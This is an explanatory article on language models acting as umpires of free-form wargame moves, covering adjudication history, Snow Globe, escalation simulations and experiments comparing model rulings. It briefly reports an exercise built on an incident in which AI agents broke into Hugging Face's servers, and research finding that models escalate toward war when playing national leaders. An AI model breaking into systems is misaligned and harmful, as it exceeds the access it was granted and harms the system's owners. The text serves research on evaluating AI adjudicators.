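# Language models as umpires of free-form moves in wargames

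## What an umpire does in a free-form wargame

The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (2013), a manual for the college's game designers, follows the analyst Peter Perla in defining a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that involves no actual forces, in which the players' decisions affect events, and events in turn affect their decisions. Armed forces use wargames to test plans and train officers, and businesses, diplomats and cybersecurity teams use them too.

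A player acts for one side, or for one office within a side. The umpire, whom many manuals call the adjudicator, decides what each player's move achieves and reports the result to the players. Officers and civilian experts have done this job, and some wargames have used rulebooks for it. Designers have begun to give all or part of the job to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. One example is Snow Globe, the software introduced in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024).

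### Why a written move needs a ruling

Suppose the coastguard of one country, Red, has seized a merchant ship from another, Blue, and the Blue player has to respond. In a game with a fixed menu, the player might choose between sending a frigate, imposing sanctions and waiting. The designer has decided beforehand what each choice can lead to. For example, a player who sends the frigate might roll a six-sided die, freeing the ship on a 5 or 6 and starting a skirmish on a 1. Everyone who looks up the same roll will get the same result.

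Suppose instead that the player writes the move. Blue asks the ship's insurer to publish the position log, which shows that the ship never left international waters, and privately offers Red's foreign minister a handover in a neutral port. This is a free-form move, an action that the player describes in its own words, and no table gives a result for it. The umpire has to judge whether the insurer would agree, whether the log would persuade anybody, whether the minister has the authority to deal, and whether publishing the log would wreck the private offer. The umpire then turns these judgements into a ruling, such as a flat success or a 40 per cent chance of success decided by a die roll. The outcome is what follows from the ruling, in the simplest case success or failure, and Red's next turn starts from there.

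Designers accept this trouble because a menu contains only the moves its author thought of, and a player who writes freely can make others. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the Naval War College quotes on the point, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

### From tables to judgement

Professional wargaming began in the 1820s, when a Prussian lieutenant, von Reisswitz, presented the chief of the general staff with Kriegsspiel ("war game"). An umpire moved blocks across a map, rolled dice, and worked out losses from printed tables, but still had to use judgement wherever the rules did not cover a situation.

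According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, players learned to exploit the rules to win, and resolving moves took so long that it distracted from the tactics the game was supposed to teach. Jakob Meckel criticised the rigid rules in print in 1873. Three years later, according to the International Kriegsspiel Society, General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed that umpires decide fights by their own judgment, either setting odds for an ordinary die or using no dice. Hanley (2017) writes in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that free umpiring then gained ground as other countries copied Prussian wargaming after the victories of 1866 and 1870.

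Free Kriegsspiel needed less bookkeeping but a much better umpire. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, by Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield of the US Army War College (2025), quotes a complaint of the time that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!" It reports that the college's faculty still feel the same burden and tried a language model to relieve it. In a three-day exercise on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, faculty fed the students' written plans to the model, which looked for points where the two plans collided and recommended an outcome. Faculty decided large-scale combat themselves and edited what the model wrote.

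### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

The Naval War College distinguishes three adjudication methods, which differ in how much freedom the umpire has. Under rigid adjudication, predetermined rules, data and procedures fix the result, as they do in chess. Under free adjudication, the umpire decides from professional judgement and experience, like a judge at an art show. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rigid result, which the lead umpire may then modify or overrule. Rigid rules leave less room for the umpire's bias but work poorly when something unexpected happens. Free adjudication is simpler and more flexible, and the college often uses it because games about whole campaigns or national strategy depend on expert judgement.

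A rigid method is hard to apply to free-form moves. Before a rulebook can resolve Blue's offer to the foreign minister, someone has to judge whether it counts as, for instance, a "diplomatic approach". One way to avoid this is to apply the rules to something other than the text. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, each player states its odds of success along with the move, and under the rigid method a rulebook converts those odds into the number that a 20-sided die has to reach. The result then depends on an estimate by the player who wants the move to succeed.

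The college also distinguishes closed from open adjudication. In closed adjudication, the umpires decide the results without the players. In open adjudication, the players arrive at the result themselves, in something like a guided discussion in front of all sides. The same handbook uses the terms differently for whole games, which are open when every player has equal access to all information and closed when players know only what they would realistically know. A language model that rules on written moves is a closed umpire unless the designer lets the players dispute its rulings.

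A game's subject does not determine how much structure the game should have. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, ran as an unstructured role-play until the first half of 2019, and its designers then rebuilt it with firmer rules (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*).

### The player's freedom and the umpire's

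Wargamers have long placed games on a single scale from analytical (many rules) to creative (few rules). In *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argue that this scale conflates how freely a player may act with how freely the umpire may respond. They give each its own axis, which yields four kinds of game.

| | Rules bind the umpire | The umpire judges freely |
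|---|---|---|
| **The player chooses among set moves** | Chess | Meckel's early free Kriegsspiel |
| **The player invents** | Diplomacy | Matrix games |

In Meckel's game, the players could only move troops on a map, while the umpire had wide discretion over the results. In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe's great powers, players may promise and threaten in any words they like, but the orders they submit come from a short list and resolve by fixed rules. Only the talk is free-form, so a computer can score the game without understanding the negotiation. In a matrix game, by contrast, a player proposes an action and argues for why it would work, and somebody has to weigh the argument.

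Computers were of little use as umpires in matrix games until language models arrived. In their review, Matlin and colleagues found that few researchers had tried to automate games of this kind, even though published work was shifting quickly towards more open-ended play. In a revised version, they also considered how much novelty a game provides to observers.

### How a language model produces a ruling

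A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Further training on instructions and people's ratings makes its continuations usable as answers. To get a ruling, the designer sends the model a prompt containing the scenario, the umpiring instructions and the player's move. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the ruling is complete. The harness is the software through which the designer calls the model, including its standing instructions, tools and length limits.

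Because the software draws each fragment at random, the same move in the same situation can receive different rulings. Suppose that when the model reaches the verdict, it gives "succeeds" a probability of 0.6 and "fails" 0.4. The move will then fail in about four runs out of ten. A setting called temperature, written T, changes these odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. As T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the more probable word approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model give its most probable answer more often, but doesn't make that answer any better.

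Rulings run to many sentences, so variation also accumulates. If an early sentence happens to describe the insurer as reluctant, the probabilities of all later words shift to fit that description. Even at zero temperature, small differences in how a provider's servers do arithmetic can change a word. Epstein had two models rule again on moves they had already ruled on, with the same dice rolls, and both changed some of the outcomes.

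Researchers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for a setup in which a language model scores a piece of work against a given standard. The practice developed around tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing or open-ended advice. Zheng and colleagues established it in 2023. In their tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged written answers rather than game moves, and its verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time.

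Umpiring resembles grading. Epstein compares rigid adjudication to a fixed scoring rule, semi-rigid adjudication to a marking scheme that the judge may adjust, free adjudication to an overall grade, and a panel of umpires to a jury. But a grader assesses the text itself, while an umpire has to predict what the act described in the text would cause, and a well-written plan to free the ship may still be a bad plan. A grade also usually ends the matter, whereas a ruling sets the situation for everyone's next turn. Most research on bias in model judges concerns grading, so applying it to umpires is an inference. Epstein calls the opposite transfer, from wargames to grading, "an argument and not a result".

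### The umpire as the dominant player

The Naval War College's glossary describes the umpire as an "impartial judge" and defines a player as a participant outside the control group, so by these definitions an umpire cannot be a player. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that this is a serious mistake. He argues that the usual methods of umpiring fail in games about unfamiliar problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, where neither experience nor data can settle what would happen. He gives two main reasons. Designers assume that umpires are impartial controllers when they are the dominant players, and they treat the players' decisions as the game's main product when the reasoning behind those decisions is more valuable.

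The umpire dominates the game because they decide the result of every move by every side, while Blue makes only one move a turn. Those results determine the situation that players see and act on in the next turn. Even an umpire with no wish to favour Blue or Red must assume something about whether insurers cooperate with governments, and the game then treats that assumption as fact. Downes-Martin therefore wants analysts to study the umpires' behaviour as closely as the players'.

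The college recognizes the danger. It tells designers to choose whether the player, the umpire or the analyst should dominate a given game, and warns that giving too much weight to one of the others can skew the result. In Downes-Martin's view, designers have less choice than that, at least when the problem is new. Stricter rules only shift the dominance to whoever wrote the tables, since that person made the rulings in advance.

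Downes-Martin's argument applies to a language model even though the model has no career to protect and no service whose doctrine it wants to see vindicated, because the argument rests on the umpire's position and not on its motives. There is reason, then, not to treat the model as a neutral controller, just as a human umpire never was one. In the exercise at the Army War College, faculty gave the model no criteria for choosing between the students' plans. It weighed them anyway, on how they balanced risk and decisiveness, how well they combined the different domains of war, and how they engaged with allies. These criteria happened to resemble the curriculum, but even odd criteria would have affected the recommended outcome and given students who wanted to do well a reason to write for them.

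Scale makes the problem worse. A human umpire's peculiarities affect only the games that person runs, but a designer can use the same model and prompt in hundreds of games, and any bias they have will affect every game. The prompt's writer also shares the umpire's dominance over the game. On the other hand, a model is easier to study in the way Downes-Martin recommends. An analyst can give it the same move twice, or change one detail, and unlike a human umpire, the model has no memory of the first ruling unless the harness supplies a record.

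### Consistent and wrong

Reproducibility is the degree to which running the same game again as described gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a game's result supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the world or the players. A game can be highly reproducible but have little validity, or the reverse.

In the seized-ship example, suppose the true chance of Red accepting the handover is 30 per cent, though nobody could know this in practice. If an umpire puts it at 70 per cent every time, Blue will recover the ship in about 70 of 100 games, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Playing 400 games shrinks the margin to about 4.5 points but brings the estimate no closer to 30 per cent. Another team that repeats the study with the same umpire will reach the same false conclusion that quiet diplomacy usually works.

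A different umpire gives odds anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent, averaging 30. Across many games the ship comes home at the right rate. But two analysts who each run a single game may get odds of 15 and 45 per cent and advise their ministers differently. Dice also add variation, which designers put there on purpose. Measuring the umpire's share therefore means holding the roll fixed and checking whether a move that succeeds under one ruling fails under another.

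The consistent umpire's error is harder to detect than the other's, because its results look like solid evidence and rerunning the game, the easiest check with a model, will not expose it. A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, cited by Epstein, describes the opposite of a valid game as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision ...". How much the error matters depends on the game's purpose. Officers practising how to write a plan under time pressure may lose little if the umpire is too generous to diplomats, but a ministry deciding whether to make the offer needs some evidence about the odds from outside the game.

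## Designing how the model rules on a move

When a language model is the umpire, the designer has to decide how much of each ruling it makes. The model can write the outcome as a story with no other constraints, describe results that a table has already fixed, set the odds for a die roll, or turn the players' orders into input for a military simulation. The umpire's judgement enters at a different point in each arrangement, and analysts can inspect it much more easily in some than in others.

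### Writing the outcome as a story

Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennen released Snow Globe as open-source software alongside *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. It uses the simplest arrangement, in which a model called "control" runs and umpires the game. Other models play the leaders, each with a short written persona, and a person can take over any of these roles, including control. Players can also form a team, whose designated leader merges their proposals into one plan. The software keeps the record of the game as a list of text entries, called the history, and includes it in the prompts. If some players should know less than others, the designer gives them separate, incomplete histories.

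Hogan and Brennen demonstrate the system with a crisis between two invented nuclear-armed countries. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan, declares independence and asks neighbouring Crimsonia to defend it. The software sends each leader's model the history, the persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Neither leader sees the other's plan. The control then receives both plans with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". The designer can change the length of time. The resulting story becomes part of the history, and the next turn starts from it.

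In a real crisis, many things happen that no leader ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks. Wargamers call these events "nature", and human umpires have to make them up. Hogan and Brennen expected this to be difficult for a model, but found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt was enough.

In their sample turn, Azuristan's president submits a six-part plan that includes economic incentives for Tyriana, more troops on the border and a publicity campaign for national unity. Crimsonia's premier offers Tyriana support and proposes a negotiated solution. The model then writes a story in which both leaders carry out their plans, several Tyrianan leaders unexpectedly defect to Azuristan, foreign governments threaten sanctions if the talks fail, and ethnic tension flares up elsewhere in both countries. But the story leaves out the economic incentives and doesn't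 show whether the talks achieved anything. The defections help Azuristan more than anything else that month, yet nothing connects them to its president's actions. An analyst who wanted to know whether incentives work against separatists could not tell whether they won these leaders over or the model added the defections as a surprise.

With this design, a new scenario takes a few paragraphs of text, players can try anything, and the model can work out what happens when two plans conflict. Hogan and Brennen ran it with a small model on an ordinary gaming laptop, so an organization with sensitive material can keep that material off outside servers. Researchers can also repeat a game many times to see a range of results, for example to compare how often hawkish and peaceful leaders end up at war.

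Hogan and Brennen report two common faults. The umpire sometimes repeats text from one move to the next or departs from the players' stated plans, usually by making up new ones. Inventing plans does more damage, because an umpire that invents Blue's plan has made Blue's decision, and the game no longer shows what Blue would do. Hogan and Brennen nevertheless warn against wishing for a model that never hallucinates (makes things up), because they think working out the consequences of a plan takes the same creativity. They have a point, but the two kinds of invention can be separated. In the seized-ship example, the umpire has to invent the foreign minister's reply but should not invent Blue's offer. A designer can list each player's orders in a fixed format and reject any story that adds to the list.

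### Describing results that a table has fixed

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed rules instead of an umpire to determine most of the outcome. Eight nations, all played by the same language model, act over 14 simulated days. Each day a nation chooses up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranges from waiting to a full nuclear attack. It may also send messages, which are the only free-form part of the game, as in Diplomacy. Actions change the nations' statistics by fixed amounts. For example, "Increase military capacities" adds one point to a nation's military capacity.

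A separate model, which Rivera and colleagues call the world model, then summarizes the day's consequences, and the nations read the summary before they choose again. The world model was always GPT-3.5 at a temperature of zero, whichever model played the nations. Rivera and colleagues instructed it to write fewer than 150 words and focus on how relations between the nations had changed. They also encouraged it to be creative and told it to leave out any uncertainty and present its predictions as things that had happened. Players need a definite situation to react to, but this instruction makes a near certainty and a wild guess look the same in the record. To tell them apart, a designer must have the model report its uncertainty in a separate field that the players do not see.

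The table does not remove the need for rulings either. In a sample game record that Rivera and colleagues print, Red starts formal peace negotiations with Pink. The menu allows the other nation to ignore such an approach, and none of Pink's actions that day concerns Red. Yet the world model wrote that Red and Pink had initiated peace negotiations, which might reduce the tension between them. It thus implicitly ruled that Pink had agreed to negotiate, and all the nations then took this as fact. Rivera and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the world model to save money and did not expect the choice to affect their results much. Downes-Martin's argument that the umpire is the dominant player is a reason to test that expectation.

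*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts the same software to an air war among six nations, with 30 actions. To measure how readily models choose targets that would kill civilians, it assigns a fixed number of expected deaths to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target. A strike on a railway station counts as 30 deaths, the rounded average of three real attacks that killed 61, 18 and 12 people. The world model's story cannot change this number. It can only influence which target a nation picks next, so the measure of harm depends much less on the umpire than it would in Snow Globe.

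The world model in Drinkall's game also has access to every nation's private actions, while the nations see a filtered record and the world model's summaries. A summary could therefore reveal a secret. The same risk exists in any free-form game whose umpire has access to everything and writes one account for all sides. Separate reports for each side reduce this risk, but somebody then has to check that the reports agree.

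The fixed menu works very well for researchers who want to count how often players take an action. A nuclear strike is the same item in every game, so nobody has to interpret a paragraph to find out whether one took place. But with a fixed menu, Blue could not have asked the insurer to publish the ship's log.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling describe a prototype for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. One player defends the Baltic states by playing cards, which change scores for escalation, morale, communications and resources. The software computes the battles from these scores and the strength of the troops. ChatGPT acts as a journalist, writing a short article after each round on what the enemy seems to have done, so the player may read about a power cut without learning who caused it. ChatGPT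 also plays the enemy and advises the player.

Weller and colleagues conclude that language models should support a game but not take over "complex, game-determining functionalities". Their evidence comes mostly from having the model play the enemy, where it favoured military action even when the prompt or the situation called for something subtler. They suspect that the card game encouraged this, and note that people who use models in open-ended games report better results. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed, and never tested it as an umpire. Their caution is reasonable, but their study is weak evidence about how a current model would rule on a written move.

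### Arguing for a move and rolling a die

In a matrix game, players give reasons as well as actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that designers of tabletop exercises most often use this format when they want to represent complex behaviour and need some structure for adjudicating it. Blue might argue that the insurer wants its ship back, that the position log is hard to dispute, and that Red's foreign minister is looking for a way out. Red might answer that publishing the log would humiliate the coastguard and make any deal look like surrender. The umpire weighs these arguments and sets the odds, and a die roll determines the outcome.

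Epstein draws on *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2023), a guide by the game designer Tom Mouat, which describes five ways to do the weighing. They range from having an umpire simply decide to estimative probability, which Mouat recommends for games about high-level policy. In that method, everybody at the table estimates the chance of success independently, and they all reveal their numbers at once so that nobody can adjust to a senior colleague's guess. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median becomes the odds, because one extreme estimate barely moves it. Mouat also records how far apart the estimates were, since a move the experts disagree about may be worth discussing whatever the die shows.

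A language model can list reasons for and against a move, set the odds alone, or serve as one member of a panel. Hogan and Brennen point to two early attempts at matrix games with a model: a 2023 conference talk by L. D. Griffin and R. Brynen's *ChatGPT plays a matrix game* (2024).

The main attraction is that each ruling leaves a record. An expert on Red's politics can dispute the claim about the minister, and another can accept the reasons but think the odds too high, without disputing the whole story. Dice also let good plans fail and bad ones succeed, in proportions that the designer can check. But rewarding arguments gives players a reason to produce more of them. If the rules count reasons, a player can split one good reason into three, and the umpire has to notice that they are the same.

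### Passing orders to a simulation

Some moves raise questions of physics that existing military software can answer, such as whether a frigate can reach a port before the captured ship does. The US military and the wider defence community commonly use the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM) to model weapons platforms and simulate conflicts. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, a human analyst normally writes down how the platforms should behave, codes this into AFSIM and examines the output. The laboratory replaced the analyst with a language model that works in a loop with the simulation. It built a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom can be a person or a model.

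In a design of this kind, Blue might write that its frigate should shadow the seized ship and keep it out of port without firing first. The model would convert this into a route, a speed, a distance to keep and a rule for when to open fire. The simulation would then compute who detects whom and what happens if somebody shoots, and the model would report the result in plain language.

Having a simulation compute the outcome is appealing because a radar's range doesn't depend on how well the player writes. Two players who order the same thing in different words are subject to the same physics, provided that the model converts both orders correctly. If it turns "shadow" into "intercept", the simulation will compute a battle that nobody ordered and report the losses down to the individual missile. A sensible precaution is to show the player the converted order and ask for confirmation before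 the simulation runs. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory calls its test a clear success and reports that it can have a new military scenario running in less than two weeks. But its news release gives no error rate for the conversion and doesn't describe how anyone checks it, so the claim about speed is better supported than any claim about accuracy.

A physics-based simulation also can't determine whether an insurer will cooperate or a minister will make a deal. A game that mixes naval and diplomatic moves needs a second way to rule on such questions, and someone has to decide which method handles each question.

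### The steps of a ruling

All these designs divide up the same work: the umpire has to understand a written move, check that it is possible, judge its chances, find out whether it succeeds, tell the players and remember the result. Snow Globe puts nearly all of this in one instruction to the model. A designer can instead make each part a separate step, give some steps to ordinary software, and keep a record of each.

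The model begins its ruling by restating the move in terms of who acts, on whom, by what means and for what purpose. Restating Blue's response to the seizure shows that it contains two moves, publishing the log and making the private offer. They need separate rulings because the insurer may agree while the minister refuses. If the software shows the restatement to the player, the player can catch a misunderstanding before it affects the game.

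The next step is to check the move against a ledger, a list of facts and resources that the software keeps outside the model. It might contain the ship's location, each side's money, forces and promises, and the names of people in office. If Red's foreign minister resigned last turn, there is nobody to receive the private offer. Simple rules can handle part of this check, and the model has to judge the rest. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, for example, only a nation with a nuclear rating of 10 may launch a nuclear strike.

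Epstein recommends the same division for AI systems that grade other AI systems' work. A fixed program checks commitments, resource claims and broken constraints, a model judges the rest, and the designers publish how much of the final score the model controls. If the model controls 15 per cent of a score that adds up points, replacing it can change that score by at most 15 per cent, though this can still reverse the order of two competitors with close scores. The model's influence is harder to calculate in a wargame, because one ruling can change every later turn, but a ledger still reduces the number of things the model can get wrong.

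Some feasible moves should succeed without a die roll, so the model has to decide which moves need one. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), a study of a horror role-playing game, treats this decision as a separate task. The model receives a summary of the situation and the player's statement, and it answers 1 if the action requires a roll or 0 if it succeeds automatically. A wargame also needs a third answer for moves that cannot work. Without it, an impossible plan still gets a small chance of working, and over hundreds of games some player will succeed with it.

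For moves that do need a roll, the model lists the considerations on both sides and then gives the odds in a form the software can read. Weller and colleagues found that their model sometimes failed to return answers in the required structure, and they had to add error handling. The harness should check that the number is present and within range, and ask again if it isn't. It should also log the failed attempts, because someone could choose the result by asking again until the number looks right.

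The software then rolls the die, because a model asked for a random number produces one that is likely to follow the text so far, and the resulting rolls may not be fair. An ordinary random number generator is fair for this purpose. Starting it from a recorded number, called a seed, also lets the software repeat the same sequence of rolls later.

After that, the model gets the restated move, the odds and the result, and writes the account the players will read. It may add detail, such as where the minister's envoy met Blue's ambassador, as long as the detail doesn't change the result.

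Finally, the software adds the new facts to the ledger, along with any assumption that the ruling relied on. If the private offer succeeded because the umpire assumed that the minister controls the coastguard, the minister still controls it next turn. *Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 study by the research organization CNA that Epstein cites, uses the term "hand wave" for events that break a game's rules because the umpires lost track of their assumptions. It proposes writing down the major ones. When a model is the umpire, having a person or a second check approve new entries is worthwhile, because otherwise a detail that the narrator made up for colour can become a fact that later rulings depend on.

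Adding steps requires more calls to the model and slows the game, and an error in the restatement will carry through to every later step. For an afternoon classroom exercise, one instruction and an attentive instructor may work just as well. Separate steps are most useful when someone intends to draw conclusions from the results.

### Why the odds come before the story

The order of the last few steps matters because everything the model has already written influences what it writes next. If the model starts with the story, it might write that the minister accepts the offer with relief. When the designer then asks for the chance that the offer would succeed, the model has to continue a text in which it has just succeeded. A figure of 80 per cent fits that text better than 30, so the number mostly reflects the story, with little independent judgement about Red. If the model gives the odds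 first and the die is rolled before the story is written, the story has to fit the odds and the result.

For the same reason, the model should set the odds before it receives the die roll. Otherwise, setting the difficulty also decides the result, whatever reasons the model gives. For example, a roll of 10 succeeds against a difficulty of 9 but fails against 12.

If the model narrates an outcome without stating the odds, an analyst would have to run the same turn perhaps a hundred times to estimate the implicit odds. When the model does state them, an expert can review them after a single run. An expert who considers 70 per cent absurd can replace it with 40 and check the logged roll to see whether the outcome would have changed.

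The model can reason about the move before giving a number, provided that its reasons concern causes and do not state the outcome. For example, it can say that the minister has made two such deals before, but not that the minister agrees. The number does not have to be accurate, but stating it lets other people check it.

### Four methods for the same move

Epstein compared four ways of setting the odds in a game that uses arguments and dice. Each player submits an action, the reasons for and against it, and a stated chance of success, *s* per cent. The umpire sets a difficulty *D* and a modifier *M*, and the software rolls a 20-sided die. The move succeeds if the roll plus *M* is at least *D*.

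Under the rigid method, a rulebook does everything and no model takes part. The difficulty is

*D* = round((100 − *s*) / 5) + 1,

which the rules keep between 1 and 20. The modifier is the number of reasons for the move minus the number against, kept between −3 and +3, plus an adjustment for resources.

In Epstein's worked example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance, so *D* = round(40 / 5) + 1 = 9. Twelve of the die's twenty faces show 9 or more, which is the player's 60 per cent again. The modifier in this case is +2, so that a roll of 7 is now enough. That makes fourteen winning faces and an implied probability of 70 per cent. In general,

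implied probability = (21 − *D* + *M*) / 20,

with limits at the ends, because a 1 always fails and a 20 beats any difficulty up to 20. The die shows 10, the total is 12, and the move succeeds.

Under the free method, a model sets the difficulty from its own view of the case and treats the player's 60 per cent as one more claim. Epstein gave the same move and the same roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which set the difficulty at 12 and added no modifier. The move now succeeds on nine of the die's twenty faces, or 45 per cent, so the roll of 10 fails. Epstein counts this as a changed outcome.

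Under the semi-rigid method, the model judges how good the arguments are, adjusts the rulebook's figures within bounds, and has to explain the adjustment and state its confidence. The fourth method uses a panel of four models from different developers: Opus 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. Each receives the same prompt as a free umpire and answers without seeing the others' answers, and the median becomes the ruling. A member may answer "not sure", although none did in 1,511 rulings.

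The modifier matters more than its size suggests. Across all the moves, the players' stated odds averaged 58.5 per cent, but the rulebook's implied probability averaged 74.3 per cent. Since the difficulty only repeats the player's estimate, the modifiers must account for the difference, about three points on the die. A player who understood the formula could claim modest odds and then list as many favourable reasons as possible. In Epstein's games a script generated the moves, so nobody was trying to exploit the formula, but human players have exploited rigid rules since Kriegsspiel.

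Epstein measured how closely each umpire followed the player's claim by correlating the player's stated odds with the difficulty the umpire set. For the rulebook the correlation is −1 by construction, because higher claimed odds always mean a lower difficulty. When the models ran without additional software, the correlation under the semi-rigid method was −0.93 for Gemini and −0.60 for Opus. Under the free method it was −0.31 for Gemini and −0.14 for Opus. The panel's correlation was +0.09, so its difficulty was practically unrelated to the player's stated odds. A designer who distrusts players' estimates may like that, but it does not make the panel's odds more accurate, since a player's claim can be right.

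The two models also applied the semi-rigid instruction quite differently. Both were invited to adjust the rulebook's difficulty where the argument warranted it, but Gemini kept it in 92.9 per cent of its rulings and Opus in 16.4 per cent. Designers therefore can't rely on the label "semi-rigid" to predict how often a model will change the difficulty. If a designer wants the model to move the difficulty by no more than two points, the software should enforce that limit.

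### Combining a panel's rulings

A panel needs a rule for turning four rulings into one, and Epstein's first attempt went wrong in an instructive way. It took the median of the four difficulties and, separately, the median of the four modifiers. One of the moves received these rulings:

| Difficulty | Modifier | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | +3 | 50% |
| 11 | +3 | 65% |
| 17 | +9 | 65% |
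| 12 | +6 | 75% |

The second and third members give the move the same chance of success, even though their difficulties are far apart, because the third sets a high difficulty and then adds a large bonus. Taking the medians of the difficulties and the modifiers separately gives a difficulty of 13 and a modifier of +4.5, a pair that no member chose.

Epstein therefore converts each member's pair into an implied probability and takes the median of those, which here is 65 per cent, equivalent to a difficulty of 8 with no modifier. Over the whole experiment, the two rules gave different results for 307 of 378 moves, with an average gap of about two points of difficulty. For the same reason, comparisons between umpires, even just two of them, should use implied probabilities. A table of difficulties alone would make the umpire who set 17 look far stricter than the one who set 11.

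### Replaying logged moves on the same dice

Epstein kept everything except the umpire as constant as possible to find out what the umpire contributes. The moves come from an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, act over six one-month turns. The game has three versions, which differ in what the actors accept as evidence of the agents' intentions. Epstein played each version with three sets of dice, which gave nine games of 42 moves, or 378 moves.

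A fixed script supplied every move. In the replay, the software sends each logged move, with its original roll, to a new umpire for a ruling. The umpire receives the scenario, the standard of evidence, the move with its arguments and established facts, and the state of the resources. It also receives its own earlier rulings in that game, the only input that differs between umpires. A human umpire would normally know much more about the game. Because the move and roll are unchanged, any difference in outcome comes from the umpire, though part of it may be random variation that would also appear if the same umpire ruled twice.

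Replaying a fixed script means that every umpire rules on the same moves. If people played a whole game under each umpire instead, they would react to the rulings. When Blue's private offer fails on the first turn, Blue writes a different move on the second, and Red answers that one. By the fifth turn the two games no longer contain the same moves, and nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the fifth ruling and how much to the first. However, the replay cannot show how a changed ruling would have altered the rest of the game. Real players might correct for one odd ruling, or it might change the course of the game.

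The experiment has other limits. It covers one scenario, and Epstein founded the consultancy that built both the exercise and the software. It also has no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so it can show that one umpire gave a move 70 per cent and another 45, but not which was closer to the truth. The procedure is easy to copy, however. A designer who logs each move, the information the umpire saw, the difficulty, the modifier and the roll can have a different umpire rule on the same moves after the game, without inviting the players back.

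## Testing whether the umpire favours the outcome that makes the best story

A model that has to write a coherent account of the month may choose an outcome that reads well over a more likely one. For example, if Blue privately offers Red's foreign minister a handover in a neutral port, the most likely result may be six weeks without a reply, but a midnight meeting, a furious admiral and a ship leaving harbour at dawn would make a better story. If the model chooses that story, it becomes what happened in the game.

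A brief search found no experiment that directly measures whether a wargame umpire favours the outcome that makes the best story. The reasons to suspect this bias come from experiments with probability questions, one study of a role-playing game, and arguments about what models learn from their training text.

### How a story distorts the odds

Detail makes an outcome easier to picture, and people tend to judge what they can picture as more likely. But each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. For any two events A and B,

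P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because whenever both happen, A happens. Psychologists call a judgement that breaks this rule the conjunction fallacy.

An umpire that favours a good story could rate a detailed outcome as more likely than a broader outcome that includes it. For example, the designer asks in one session for the chance that Red releases the ship within a month, and the umpire answers 30 per cent. In a fresh session, the designer asks for the chance that the published log embarrasses the foreign minister, who overrules the coastguard and releases the ship within a month. The umpire answers 45 per cent. The second figure can't be higher than the first, because the second outcome is only one of the ways Red could release the ship. If half of all releases would happen this way, the second answer should be 15 per cent. On a 20-sided die, the added plot raises the number of faces that release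 the ship from six to nine.

Longer plots make the problem worse. A plan with five steps, each 80 per cent likely to work if the earlier ones have, succeeds only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Because each step sounds likely, a smooth story makes it easy to miss how quickly the odds fall.

The rule applies only to details that still have to come true. If Blue's envoy negotiated a fishing agreement with this minister last year, that fact may well improve the odds, and an umpire is right to give a well-prepared move a better chance.

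The training text may also be a source of bias. More is written about a ship seizure that starts a war than about one settled by a phone call. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, make this argument about nuclear strategy, where the classic texts analyse threats and resolve and much less writing covers how to back down. Deterrence also gives governments a reason to overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They offer this imbalance as a plausible explanation of why models escalate when they play national leaders. They don't measure its effect or discuss umpires' rulings, but a model acting as umpire draws on the same text.

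The designer's prompt can have a similar effect. Snow Globe's prompt calls for a "cohesive narrative" and unexpected consequences, and a letter that gets no reply fits neither well. This cause is the easiest to remove, since the designer only has to change a sentence.

These mechanisms don't all bias the umpire in the same direction. Detail can make an elaborate failure seem more likely as easily as an elaborate success, training text may favour escalation, and a request for cohesion discourages failures, delays and months in which nothing changes. An umpire could therefore let diplomacy succeed too often in one game and make war too likely in another, and a designer who checks only the average success rate could miss both errors.

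### Conjunction errors in recent models

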